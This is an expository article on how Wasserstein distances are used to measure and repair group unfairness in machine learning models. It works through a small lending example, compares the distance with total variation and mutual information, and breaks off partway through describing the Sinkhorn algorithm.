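# Wasserstein distances in fair machine learning: measuring, repairing and learning across groups and domains

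## What group fairness asks and what a Wasserstein distance measures

Fair machine learning studies whether predictive models treat groups of people differently, and how to change the models that do. Banks, employers and insurers use such models to score people, for instance on how likely they are to repay a loan. A model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, because it learns from past records and tends to reproduce any bias in them. Deleting the column for sex or race does little good, because other columns reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such columns redundant encodings.

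A Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things as efficiently as possible. Fairness researchers use it to measure how differently a model scores two groups, to find the smallest change that brings the scores together, and to train models that carry less information about the group.

### Three criteria and when to ask for them

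The sensitive attribute S is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race. A model takes inputs X, such as income and past debts, and produces a prediction Ŷ, which may be a score or a yes-or-no decision. The true label Y is the actual outcome, here whether the person repays.

Suppose a lender scores applicants between 0 and 1 and grants a loan to everyone at 0.5 or above. Group A has three applicants, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Group B has three, with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The lender accepts one of the three applicants from A and two of the three from B.

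Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision that means equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The lender fails this test because it accepts 1/3 of one group and 2/3 of the other. The disparate impact ratio divides the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate by the advantaged group's, which gives 0.5 here. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) took the ratio from US employment practice, where a value below 0.8 is the usual warning sign. Acceptance rates of 2% and 4% also give a ratio of 0.5, though they differ by only two percentage points.

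Equality of opportunity compares only people who share a true label, and requires the rate of correct prediction among them to be the same in every group. Hardt and colleagues state it for the favorable label, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)

Requiring equal rates among the defaulters too gives their stricter condition, equalized odds.

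The same decisions about these six people can satisfy one criterion and fail another. Suppose that everyone who scored 0.6 or more would repay and nobody else would. The lender then makes no mistakes, and equality of opportunity holds because every good borrower gets a loan, but the disparate impact ratio is 0.5. Now suppose that A's applicant at 0.4 would also repay, and scores low only because the lender's records undervalue people in A. The lender then lends to only one of A's two good borrowers but to both of B's, so its decisions fail equality of opportunity too.

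The choice of criterion depends largely on which of those stories one believes. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) takes its names for the two positions from earlier work by Friedler and colleagues. Under "we're all equal", gaps in the records come from discrimination or bad data, so parity is the natural criterion. Under "what you see is what you get", the records are accurate, so it is enough to treat people correctly given their labels. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) pairs these positions with demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively. The data cannot show which position is right, because nobody observes people's true properties apart from the records.

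Equality of opportunity suits cases where wrongful refusals are the main harm, a point that *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) makes about false negatives, but it requires reliable labels. The disparate impact ratio requires only the decisions made for each group, so an auditor can compute it without seeing the model.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which calls parity "statistical parity", describes several ways to satisfy it while treating people badly. A firm can invite unqualified members of a minority to interviews to build a record that excuses later refusals. An advertiser can show an offer to equal shares of both groups, but in one of them only to people who have no use for it. An employer can also treat people badly without malice, by looking for talent among finance students when the most talented members of one group mostly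 study engineering. Hardt and colleagues add that parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups. If the lender in the example made no mistakes, parity would force it either to lend to a defaulter in A or to turn away a good borrower in B.

### From one cut-off to the whole distribution

The lender's ratio of 0.5 belongs to a single cut-off. Other cut-offs give other verdicts on the same scores:

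| Cut-off | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

For scores, it makes sense to apply demographic parity to the entire distribution, because if the two groups' distributions are the same, their acceptance rates are equal at every cut-off. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen et al., 2020) uses this strong form of parity for models that predict a number, such as a wage, where there may be no cut-off at all. When the distributions differ, optimal transport provides a measure of how much.

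Picture each group's scores as sand on a line, a third of the sand at each score. A transport plan lays down how much sand goes from each point x of A's pile to each point y of B's. Formally it is a table of nonnegative amounts π(x, y) whose rows add up to A's distribution and whose columns add up to B's. The two distances that matter here are

W1(A, B) = min over π of Σ π(x, y) · |x − y|

W2(A, B) = √( min over π of Σ π(x, y) · |x − y|² )

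W1 is the smallest average distance the sand can travel, and computer scientists also call it the earthmover distance. W2 is the square root of the smallest average squared distance. A transport map is stricter than a plan because it must send all the sand at x to a single place. Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in terms of maps, and Leonid Kantorovich later relaxed it to plans, which may split a pile. A map may not exist when the groups differ in size. If B had two applicants, each would hold half of B's sand, and A's three piles, each a third of its sand, could fill those halves only if one pile were split.

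In the example, there are two ways to move A's scores onto B's. The first shifts every score up by 0.2, so that 0.2 goes to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8. The second leaves the scores at 0.4 and 0.6 alone, since B already has scores there, and moves the score at 0.2 to 0.8. Under W1 both plans give 0.2, because three moves of 0.2 add up to one move of 0.6. W2 uses squared distances, which average 0.04 for the first plan and 0.12 for the second, so W2 is √0.04 = 0.2 and only the first plan attains it. More generally, *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) explains that for smooth distributions on a line the best map is unique under W2, while several maps can be equally good under W1. This matters for a fairness repair because the first plan raises three people's scores a little, while the second moves the lowest scorer in A above everyone else in A.

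### Formulas on the line

Nobody has to search for the best plan when the data are single numbers. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, give the recipe for two lists of equal length: sort both, pair lowest with lowest and so on up, and average the gaps (for W2, average the squared gaps and take the root). The general version uses the quantile function Q(u), the smallest score such that at least a share u of the group lies at or below it. Then

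W1(A, B) = ∫₀¹ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| du

W2(A, B)² = ∫₀¹ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|² du

The distance between two groups on a line is therefore the distance between their quantile functions. The best map from A to B keeps each person's rank and assigns the score at that rank in B. It sends a score x to Q_B(F_A(x)), where F_A(x) is the share of A at or below x and Q_B is B's quantile function. For example, the applicant in A who scores 0.4 is two thirds of the way up the group, and the score at that rank in B is 0.6.

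W1 has another form that speaks directly to the lender's problem:

W1(A, B) = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

The difference between F_A and F_B at t is the difference in acceptance rates at cut-off t. W1 adds up these differences over all cut-offs. In the example, the difference is 1/3 everywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, so W1 is again 0.2. For scores between 0 and 1, W1 is the average difference in acceptance rates if a lender chooses the cut-off at random.

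The square of W2 is the squared difference between the two averages plus a term for the difference in shape. Group A's scores average 0.4 and group B's average 0.6, and the two distributions have the same shape, so the whole distance comes from the averages. For two normal distributions with means m and standard deviations σ, W2² = (m_A − m_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)². Two groups with equal averages can therefore still be far apart in W2 if a model spreads one group's scores widely and bunches the other's in the middle.

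Published distances may not be directly comparable, because they can refer to different pairs of distributions. Fernandes Machado and colleagues report the largest W1 distance between any one group and the whole population. In the example, with equal-sized groups, this is 0.1, because group A is half as far from the pooled scores as from group B. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) instead averages the W2 distance over pairs of groups.

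### The dual form of W1

Sorting works only in one dimension. The vectors inside a neural network have hundreds of coordinates and no natural order, so for them researchers mostly use a different formula for W1. Peyré and Cuturi explain the idea behind it with an example about shipping. An operator needs to move goods from warehouses to factories but cannot compute the cheapest plan. A contractor offers to do it, quoting one price for collecting at each warehouse and another for delivering to each factory. The operator can check, for each warehouse x and factory y, that collecting at x and delivering to y together cost no more than shipping directly from x to y. If the prices must pass this check for every pair, the most the contractor can charge in total equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

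When the shipping cost is plain distance, the two price lists collapse into one function f, and the result is

W1(A, B) = sup over f of ( average of f over B − average of f over A )

Here f ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions, which never change faster than their input, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|. *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (Fernandes Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac, 2023) gives the formula as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. In the example, f(x) = x gives 0.2, the difference between the averages 0.6 and 0.4, and the even shift also gives 0.2. Since any allowed f gives a lower bound on W1 and any plan gives an upper bound, both are optimal. In many dimensions, an auxiliary network called the critic can take the place of f and be trained to make the difference as large as possible.

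### A meeting point for the groups

Bringing the groups together requires a common destination. Moving A onto B would do, and so would moving B onto A. The Wasserstein barycenter is the compromise, the distribution ν that minimizes

w_A · W2(A, ν)² + w_B · W2(B, ν)²

for weights w_A and w_B that add up to 1. On a line one finds it by averaging the quantile functions, as Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, notes. With equal weights the example gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each applicant moves by 0.1, and the weighted sum is 0.01, against 0.02 for moving A the whole way onto B. If B had three times as many applicants and the weights followed group size, the barycenter would lie closer to B, at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75.

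With scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in both groups, the cut-off of 0.5 accepts two of the three applicants from each. If the lender required scores above 0.5, it would accept one of the three from each group, so parity would still hold. Whether the change in scores did any good depends on the labels. If A's middle applicant would have repaid, the lender has found a good borrower it used to refuse, but otherwise it has made a bad loan for the sake of parity.

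Zehlike and colleagues prefer the barycenter to the advantaged group's distribution for two reasons. It does not impose one group's scores on everybody else, and it preserves as much as possible of the information in the lender's original scores because it minimizes the average squared Wasserstein distance to the groups' distributions.

### Where the idea came from

The Wasserstein distance entered fairness research through work by Dwork and colleagues on treating similar people similarly. They assumed a metric d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and a classifier M that gives each person a probability for each outcome. M treats similar people similarly if the total variation distance between M(x) and M(y), the largest difference in the probability of any event, never exceeds d(x, y). They then asked when such a classifier also treats the two groups alike.

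"Fairness Through Awareness" bounds how much acceptance rates can differ between two groups when a classifier treats similar people similarly, meaning that its acceptance probabilities for any two people x and y differ by at most d(x, y). The largest difference any such classifier can produce is at most the earthmover distance between the groups, with d as the cost of moving, and it equals that distance whenever no two people are more than 1 apart. The upper bound follows from pairing the members of the two groups according to the cheapest plan. Acceptance probabilities within a pair differ by at most d(x, y), so the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most the average of d(x, y) over all the pairs, which is the earthmover distance.

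In the example, let d be the difference in score. A lender that grants a loan with probability equal to the score treats similar people similarly, as the theorem requires. It accepts on average 40% of A and 60% of B, and this difference of 0.2 equals the bound. The cut-off at 0.5 produces a larger difference, 1/3, which is possible only because it breaks the theorem's condition. Applicants at 0.4 and 0.6 are only 0.2 apart, but the first never gets the loan and the second always does.

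If the groups lie far apart, treating similar people alike will not produce parity. Dwork and colleagues proposed fair affirmative action for this case. It transports the disadvantaged group onto the other group with the least total movement that keeps similar members close together, then applies a classifier built for the other group to both. Parity holds up to a chosen tolerance, and similar people are treated alike within each group. Across groups, similar treatment holds only on average, with an expected violation no larger than the average distance moved in the transport. Much of the later work on repair varies this method, mainly by changing the target distribution.

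The weak point is the similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues call its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization could supply it. Methods that work on a model's scores avoid the problem by measuring how far apart people are by the difference in their scores, which is reasonable only to the extent that the scores can be trusted.

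### Groups, domains and places to intervene

Suppose A and B are instead two hospitals and the six numbers are readings from their scanners. The arithmetic stays the same. A model trained at the first hospital may fail at the second because the second hospital's readings run 0.2 higher, and adjusting for this is a domain adaptation problem. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues define the standard case as one task and one set of features with two different distributions, P_source(X) ≠ P_target(X). A group gap has the same form, P(X | S = A) ≠ P(X | S = B), so the same plans and distances apply. Engineers adapting the model trust the source labels and want them to stay right after the move, whereas a lender closing a gap between groups may have good reason to doubt the labels themselves.

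Engineers can act at three points. Before training, they can change the inputs X. Feldman and colleagues do this without changing the labels, so that any strong classifier can learn from the repaired data. During training, which they must control for this approach, they can add a constraint or penalty to the model's objective so that its predictions, or its internal representation Z (the vector it computes from an input), differ less between the groups. After training, they can adjust the predictions Ŷ, as in the barycenter example above. This works for a bank that buys scores from an outside firm and never sees the model, a case Zehlike and colleagues consider. The method in *EquiPy* needs only the scores and the sensitive attribute, not the labels.

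Adjusting predictions in this way requires the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding on the loan. Both groups have an applicant who scored 0.4. After the repair, the applicant from A has a score of 0.5 and gets the loan, while the applicant from B has a score of 0.3 and does not.

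## Choosing a distance: Wasserstein, total variation or mutual information

In the running example, the lender both computes the scores and makes the loans, but often separate parties do these jobs. One organization releases a dataset, or trains an encoder that turns each record into a representation Z, and others later build models on it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, call them the data producer and the data consumers, and want the producer to be responsible for fairness. Because the producer cannot inspect future models, it needs a distance between the groups that, when small, limits how unequally any later model can treat them.

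Several distances compare groups A and B by averaging each function in some family over each group and taking the largest difference between the two averages. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011), a survey in probability theory, defines its distances this way. For W1, the family is the 1-Lipschitz functions. For total variation distance (TV), it is every yes-or-no rule, a function that equals 1 on some set of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the functions represent later models, the choice of distance determines which models the producer has a guarantee against.

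### Total variation and the best guess at the group

A yes-or-no model accepts the people whose inputs fall in some set G and refuses the rest. Its parity gap, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, is |P_A(G) − P_B(G)|. TV is the largest value this can take:

TV(A, B) = max over G of |P_A(G) − P_B(G)| = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_B(x)|

In the example, both groups have a third of their members at 0.4 and a third at 0.6. They differ only at 0.2 and 0.8, so TV is ½ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3. The lender's cut-off at 0.5 produces a gap of 1/3, the largest possible for any rule based on these scores.

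TV also measures how well somebody could guess S from X. The balanced error rate of a guess is the average of two shares, the members of A it mistakes for B and the members of B it mistakes for A. Tossing a coin gets 1/2 whatever the sizes of the groups. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, prove that

lowest balanced error rate = (1 − TV) / 2

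To prove this, suppose someone guesses "B" for every input in G and "A" for all others. They are wrong about a share P_A(G) of A and a share 1 − P_B(G) of B, which averages to ½ (1 − [P_B(G) − P_A(G)]). The error is lowest for the G that maximizes P_B(G) − P_A(G), and that maximum is TV. In the example the lowest error rate is 1/3, and guessing the group from the cut-off at 0.5 achieves it, misclassifying one person in three in each group.

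The disparate impact ratio follows from the same quantity. A classifier that accepts a share a of the disadvantaged group can accept at most a + TV of the other group, so

disparate impact ratio ≥ 1 / (1 + TV/a)

del Barrio and colleagues print this with a strict inequality, but the example reaches equality: with a = 1/3 and TV = 1/3 the bound is 0.5, which is the lender's actual ratio. To keep the ratio at 0.8 or above for certain, TV must be no larger than a/4. That is 1/12 if the later user accepts a third of group A, and 0.005 if the later user is a university that admits 2% of it. Selective users therefore need much closer groups than generous ones.

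On this evidence TV is the natural distance for fairness, and del Barrio and colleagues agree. They use Wasserstein distances instead because TV is hard to compute and transport provides a way to move the data.

### What a small W1 leaves open

If a later model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, the groups' average outputs differ by at most L · W1. This bound covers smooth models but not cut-offs, because a cut-off jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and so has no finite L.

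Suppose we repair the example by moving B's scores to 0.201, 0.401 and 0.601, a thousandth above A's. W1 falls from 0.2 to 0.001. A logistic model whose output changes by at most 2.5 per unit of score would then give the two groups average outputs within 0.0025 of each other. But a cut-off at 0.4005 accepts one of three from A and two of three from B, as the old cut-off did. A rule based on the third decimal place identifies everyone's group, so TV is 1.

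*RECAST* (2026) uses the W1 distance between the groups' scores as a "threshold-invariant" measure of disparity. W1 does not depend on a particular threshold because it averages the gap between groups over all thresholds, so it can be small even when the gap is large at the one a lender picks.

One remedy within the Wasserstein family is to use a stricter order, such as W∞. W1 and W2 both average the score gaps between people of equal rank in different groups, while W∞ bounds the gap at every rank, as *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) explains. If the gaps at three ranks are 0, 0 and 0.3, then W1 = 0.1, W2 ≈ 0.17 and W∞ = 0.3, while a gap of 0.1 at every rank makes all three distances 0.1. Even when W∞ is small, acceptance rates can still differ widely at some cut-offs.

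The other is to check how bunched the scores are. Suppose B's scores have a density that never exceeds C, and that at some cut-off the acceptance rates differ by K. To one side of that cut-off the difference can shrink no faster than C per unit of score, so the area between the two distribution functions contains a triangle of height K and base K/C. That area is W1, and therefore

K ≤ √(2 · C · W1)

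*Fundamentals of Stein's method* uses a bound of this kind when one of the distributions is normal or exponential. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (C = 1) and W1 = 0.02, no cut-off can produce a gap above 0.2. The square root makes the guarantee weak, but an auditor can calculate it from W1 and a histogram.

### All the distances on the same scores

Mutual information I(X;S) is the average number of bits of information that X gives about S. When the two groups are the same size, identifying a person's group takes one bit. In the example, a score of 0.2 or 0.8 identifies the group, and a score of 0.4 or 0.6 gives no information about it. A third of the people have a score of 0.2 or 0.8, so the mutual information is 1/3 bit.

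Mutual information is built from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of P_A(x)/P_B(x) over group A. The KL divergence between groups A and B is infinite here because A has a member with a score of 0.2 and B has none. Mutual information stays finite because it compares each group with the pooled population, where every score that occurs has positive probability.

In the table, group A stays at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 while group B moves. The last row makes sense if the numbers are values of one coordinate of a learned representation, since scores can't exceed 1.

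| B's scores | W1 | Largest gap at any cut-off | TV | Mutual information | Lowest balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (original) | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 bit | 1/3 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 (halfway to A) | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.201, 0.401, 0.601 | 0.001 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 10.4, 10.6, 10.8 (ten units up) | 10.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

Moving B halfway toward A halves W1 but triples TV, because the groups no longer have any scores in common. A partial repair can have this effect. TV and mutual information reach their maximum of 1 as soon as the groups stop overlapping, whether they are a thousandth apart or ten units apart. Moving B slightly then changes neither measure, so their gradients are zero and can't guide training. W1 falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 that B moves back toward A, however far apart the groups are. This is the main reason for using W1 as a training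 penalty, but TV still matters to whoever receives the representation afterwards.

### Inequalities between the distances

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect the known relations among ten such measures. One of them follows from leaving the mass that the groups share where it is and moving only the rest, which is a share TV of the total and travels at most the diameter D of the space:

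W1 ≤ D · TV

The example's scores span 0.6, and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which is exactly W1. This calculation corresponds to the transport plan that moves only the score at 0.2. If any two different scores were 1 apart, that plan would have the smallest total transport distance, 1/3. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that TV is W1 with this distance. The earthmover bound of Dwork and colleagues therefore becomes TV when the similarity metric puts any two different people 1 apart, and every classifier then meets the requirement to treat similar people similarly.

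In general no inequality runs the other way, since W1 can shrink to nothing while TV stays at 1. There is an exception when inputs take finitely many values at least d apart:

d · TV ≤ W1

Suppose a lender reports scores only in steps of 10 points, and the W1 distance between the groups' reported scores is 1 point. Then TV is at most 0.1, so no later user of those scores can produce a parity gap above 0.1. W1 gives this guarantee because the scores are coarse, provided that the lender measures it after rounding.

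Pinsker's inequality connects TV to the KL divergence:

2 · TV² ≤ KL

Here KL is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). If the divergence is 0.02 nats, TV is at most 0.1. When the divergence is infinite, as in the example, the inequality gives no useful bound on TV.

### Adding noise to turn W1 into a guarantee

The thousandth-apart repair failed because a later user could read the third decimal place. Blurring the scores prevents that. If the producer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, then

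TV after noise ≤ W1 / (σ √(2π))

*Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014), an information theory paper, proves this by pairing people. Suppose the plan that attains W1 pairs a member of A with a member of B at distance δ. Adding noise turns each of them into a bell curve, and the TV distance between the two curves is at most δ/(σ√(2π)). Averaging over the pairs replaces δ with W1. The bound holds in any number of dimensions if W1 uses ordinary straight-line distance. A companion result bounds the KL divergence after noise by W2²/(2σ²).

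With W1 = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, TV drops from 1 to at most 0.04, while the noise changes scores by about 0.01. For the original groups, with W1 = 0.2, the same formula requires σ of about 1.6 to bring TV down to 0.05, and noise of that size would obscure scores that lie between 0 and 1. Noise therefore suits a final step, after transport has brought the groups close together. It works only if later users never get the scores from before the noise was added, and it can give two identical applicants different scores.

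### What mutual information guarantees

The output of a model that uses only Z cannot contain more information about S than Z does. This makes mutual information attractive to a data producer, but it doesn't show how a limit in bits affects acceptance rates. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) shows that I(Z;S) is bounded below by an increasing function of the parity gap Δ of any decision rule that uses Z, so capping the information also caps the gap.

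Their argument has three steps. The parity gap of any rule is at most the total absolute difference between the groups' distributions of Z. The mutual information is the average KL divergence from each group to the pooled population, weighted by group size. A sharpened form of Pinsker's inequality then bounds each of these divergences from below. If π is the share of one group, the leading term of the result, in nats, is

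I(Z;S) ≥ ½ π(1 − π) Δ²

The total absolute difference in the first step is twice TV, and the gap can never exceed TV itself, so the bound is looser than it need be. Using TV puts 2Δ in place of Δ and makes the right-hand side four times larger:

I(Z;S) ≥ 2 π(1 − π) Δ²

In the example, the mutual information is 1/3 bit, or 0.231 nats. The published bound allows a gap of up to 1.36, which rules out nothing because no gap can exceed 1. The sharper bound allows up to 0.68, and the true maximum is 1/3. Both bounds are weaker when one group is small, because π(1 − π) is smaller. At 0.01 nats, the sharper bound allows a gap of 0.14 between groups of equal size and 0.24 when one group is a tenth of the population.

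Luo and colleagues argue that the bound is too conservative to use. They read off a graph in Gupta and colleagues' paper that a representation of the UCI Adult income dataset with 0.035 nats of information gave a parity gap of about 0.15. The bound guarantees a gap that small only if the information is at most 0.0025 nats. The sharper version raises this limit to 0.01 nats, which cuts the discrepancy from a factor of 14 to a factor of 3.5. Some of the remaining discrepancy may not be slack in the bound, since the graph shows the parity gap only for the classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained, and another classifier on the same representation could have a larger one.

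They also tested the bound directly. To keep every gap under 0.2 with 90% confidence, their procedure limited an upper estimate of the information to 0.0044 nats. The resulting gaps were near zero, far below the 0.2 limit, and the predictions were correspondingly less accurate.

Mutual information is hard to estimate. One upper bound also counts what Z reveals about X within each group, so reducing it removes useful detail. Luo and colleagues found that the contrastive estimate Gupta and colleagues use tends to be too low, in which case the promised cap does not hold.

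Luo and colleagues instead train an adversary to guess S from Z, measure its parity gap on separate data, and put a confidence interval around it. For yes-or-no predictions the gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S), so an adversary that maximizes the covariance also maximizes the gap. By the error-rate theorem, the largest gap over all later models is TV, although Luo and colleagues write that no known function relates the two. TV is hard to measure, however, and an adversary gives only a lower bound on it. If a better adversary exists, the guarantee is too optimistic, which is the objection Gupta and colleagues raised against adversarial methods.

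### The Wasserstein dependency measure

Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions of a pair of variables. One is the joint distribution, which records how the variables actually occur together, and the other is the product of the marginals, which is how they would occur if they were independent. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, keep the comparison and replace the divergence with W1:

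I_W(U, V) = W1( P(U, V), P(U) P(V) )

They wanted representations that capture more of an image, so they maximized it. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, minimize it between a classifier's predictions and the sensitive attribute. Their justification is a lemma about hard labels, where the prediction and the group are both categories written as vectors with a single 1. With distances between vectors given by the p-norm,

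I_W(Ŷ, S) = (2^(1/p) / 2) · Σ_s P(S = s) · Σ_y |P(Ŷ = y | S = s) − P(Ŷ = y)|

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of parity gaps, each between one group and the whole population. A similar formula, conditioned on the true label, gives gaps in equality of opportunity.

The lemma holds because any two different labels are the same distance apart, so W1 depends only on how much mass has to move. On hard labels, the dependency measure is therefore equivalent to total variation. In the example, with two equal groups and the cut-off at 0.5, each group's acceptance rate is 1/6 away from the overall rate of 1/2. With p = 1 the measure is 1/3, the ordinary parity gap. If group A made up only a tenth of the applicants, the measure would be 0.12 for the same gap, because the sum weights groups by size. A penalty based on this measure protects a small minority less, so a user who wants equal protection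 has to reweight the groups.

Distances between values matter again when one of the variables is continuous, but their effect can level off. Suppose S in the example is coded as 0 or 1 and distances are added across the two coordinates. The dependency between X and S is then 0.1 for the original groups and only 0.5 when B moves ten units away, and moving B further does not raise it. Changing a person's group label counts as a distance of just 1, so the joint distribution can be turned into the independent one without moving anyone across the gap. This version of the measure therefore loses the training signal that W1 between the groups keeps. Leteno and colleagues measure the dependency between the hidden vectors of two networks, one trained on the task and the other to predict the sensitive attribute. Both variables then have a geometry, but as a result the lemma's exact match with parity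 gaps does not carry over to the quantity they train on.

### Sample limits and the choice of scale

Both groups of researchers prefer W1 partly because mutual information is hard to estimate. They cite *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018), which considers methods that use N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with 99% probability for every distribution. It proves that such a method will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true value is.

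Rare events cause this. The simplest argument uses KL divergence. Suppose a distribution q is very far from p, and we replace 1/N of q's mass with mass from p. The divergence from p to the mixture is then at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including nothing from p, in which case they are indistinguishable from a sample from q. A method that has to be right about the mixture therefore cannot give a value much above ln N for q either.

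The limit hardly matters when comparing groups. With a million samples it is about 33 nats, or 47 bits, while group membership carries at most 1 bit for two groups and 10 bits for a thousand. It could matter for Leteno and colleagues, who measure the dependence between two hidden vectors, and for Ozair and colleagues, whose images share a great deal of information. A producer with two groups instead has to show that the information is small. This requires an upper bound, which is hard to establish because some combination of features that nobody has tried may still reveal the group. W1 is also hard to estimate from samples, and the difficulty grows with the number of dimensions.

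Unlike TV and mutual information, W1 also requires a meaningful distance between inputs. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies W1 by 1,000 and leaves the other two unchanged. If the same vector contains age in years and income in dollars, a gap of ten years counts as much as a gap of ten dollars. Ozair and colleagues concede that requiring a metric can look like assuming the solution, since a representation is supposed to provide a sensible one. They reply that the starting metric expresses prior beliefs about the task, and they use Euclidean distance.

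Because W1 depends on scale, an encoder can reduce a W1 fairness penalty without removing any information about the group. It can multiply Z by 0.01, which cuts W1 a hundredfold, and the next layer can multiply by 100 to recover the original Z. Training with W1 therefore requires either fixing the scale of Z or limiting how steep later models can be.

Measuring one coordinate at a time makes estimation easier, but a distance of zero in every coordinate no longer guarantees that the groups have the same distribution. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) compares groups this way in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, using TV, W1 and the Fréchet distance, which compares only means and covariances. TV responds to the largest differences in probability, and W1 to shifts and changes of shape. Suppose group A's vectors are (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal numbers, and group B's are (0,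 1) and (1, 0) in equal numbers. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, so every coordinate-wise TV and W1 is zero, but the two coordinates together always identify the group.

### Kernel distances

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is defined in the same way but with a different family of functions, those of limited size in a space defined by a kernel, which measures similarity between points. Its estimate is an average over pairs of points, so it needs no critic. The guarantee covers only later models in the same family. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves such a guarantee for a related measure, distance covariance. The gap in average output is at most M/(2π(1 − π)) times the square root of the distance covariance, where M limits the size of the later model. For hard decisions, the bound needs an extra term for how poorly such models approximate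 them. *FairSplit* (2026) proves a similar bound with another kernel measure of dependence, for the gap between groups' average outputs before the model picks a class. Under all these measures, exact independence carries over to every later model, so their guarantees differ only when some dependence remains.

### What to use when

| Situation | What to measure | What a small value guarantees | Main weakness |
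|---|---|---|---|
| One score, cut-off still undecided | W1 between the groups' scores | A small gap in acceptance rates on average over cut-offs | One cut-off can still have a large gap |
| One score, any cut-off possible | The largest gap at any cut-off | A small gap at every cut-off | Covers only cut-offs on that score |
| Data or a representation for unknown users | TV, from the balanced error of the best guesser one can train | A small parity gap for every later model | A weak guesser makes TV look too small |
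| The same, with a penalty in bits | Mutual information | A parity gap of at most √(I / (2π(1 − π))), with I in nats | Loose bound, and estimates can be too low |
| Training while the groups are far apart | W1 on representations of fixed scale | Similar average outputs from smooth models | Sharp decision rules can still separate the groups |
| W1 already small, users unknown | W1, then Gaussian noise | TV of at most W1/(σ√(2π)) | Noise costs accuracy and consistency |
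| Hard labels and several groups | The dependency measure, or the parity gaps themselves | A small weighted sum of parity gaps | Small groups count for little |
| Later models known to be smooth | MMD or distance covariance | Similar average outputs from models in the kernel's family | Hard decisions need an extra term |

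## Estimating the distance from samples and testing a model for unfairness

An auditor usually computes the distance from a sample of the people the model scores. Computing time grows quickly with the number of records. Sampling also introduces an error that can be larger than the unfairness the auditor is looking for.

### Ways to compute the distance

For a single score, an auditor can compute the Wasserstein distance by sorting the samples. Sorting takes about n log n steps for n people, so an ordinary laptop can handle millions. The auditor only has to choose between W1 and W2. The usual mistake is to apply this method to each column separately when the data have many columns.

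For vectors, finding the best transport plan is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle. Fernandes Montesuma and colleagues report that solving it exactly takes about n³ log n steps for n people in each group, so doubling n takes more than eight times as long. The table of costs for moving between people in the two groups alone has n² entries, or 400 million when each group has 20,000 people. The analyst must choose how to calculate these costs, and the typical mistake is to leave the columns in mismatched units.

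Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the problem much cheaper by rewarding plans that spread the mass out:

minimize Σ π(x, y) · c(x, y) − ε · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(x, y) log π(x, y)

H is the entropy of the plan, and ε sets how much weight it gets. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) explains that the best plan is then a fixed table K with each row and each column multiplied by its own factor. The Sinkhorn iteration finds these factors using a(x) and b(y), the shares of group A at x and group B at y.

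1. Compute K(x, y) = exp(−c(x, y)/ε) for every pair, and set every column factor v(y) to 1.
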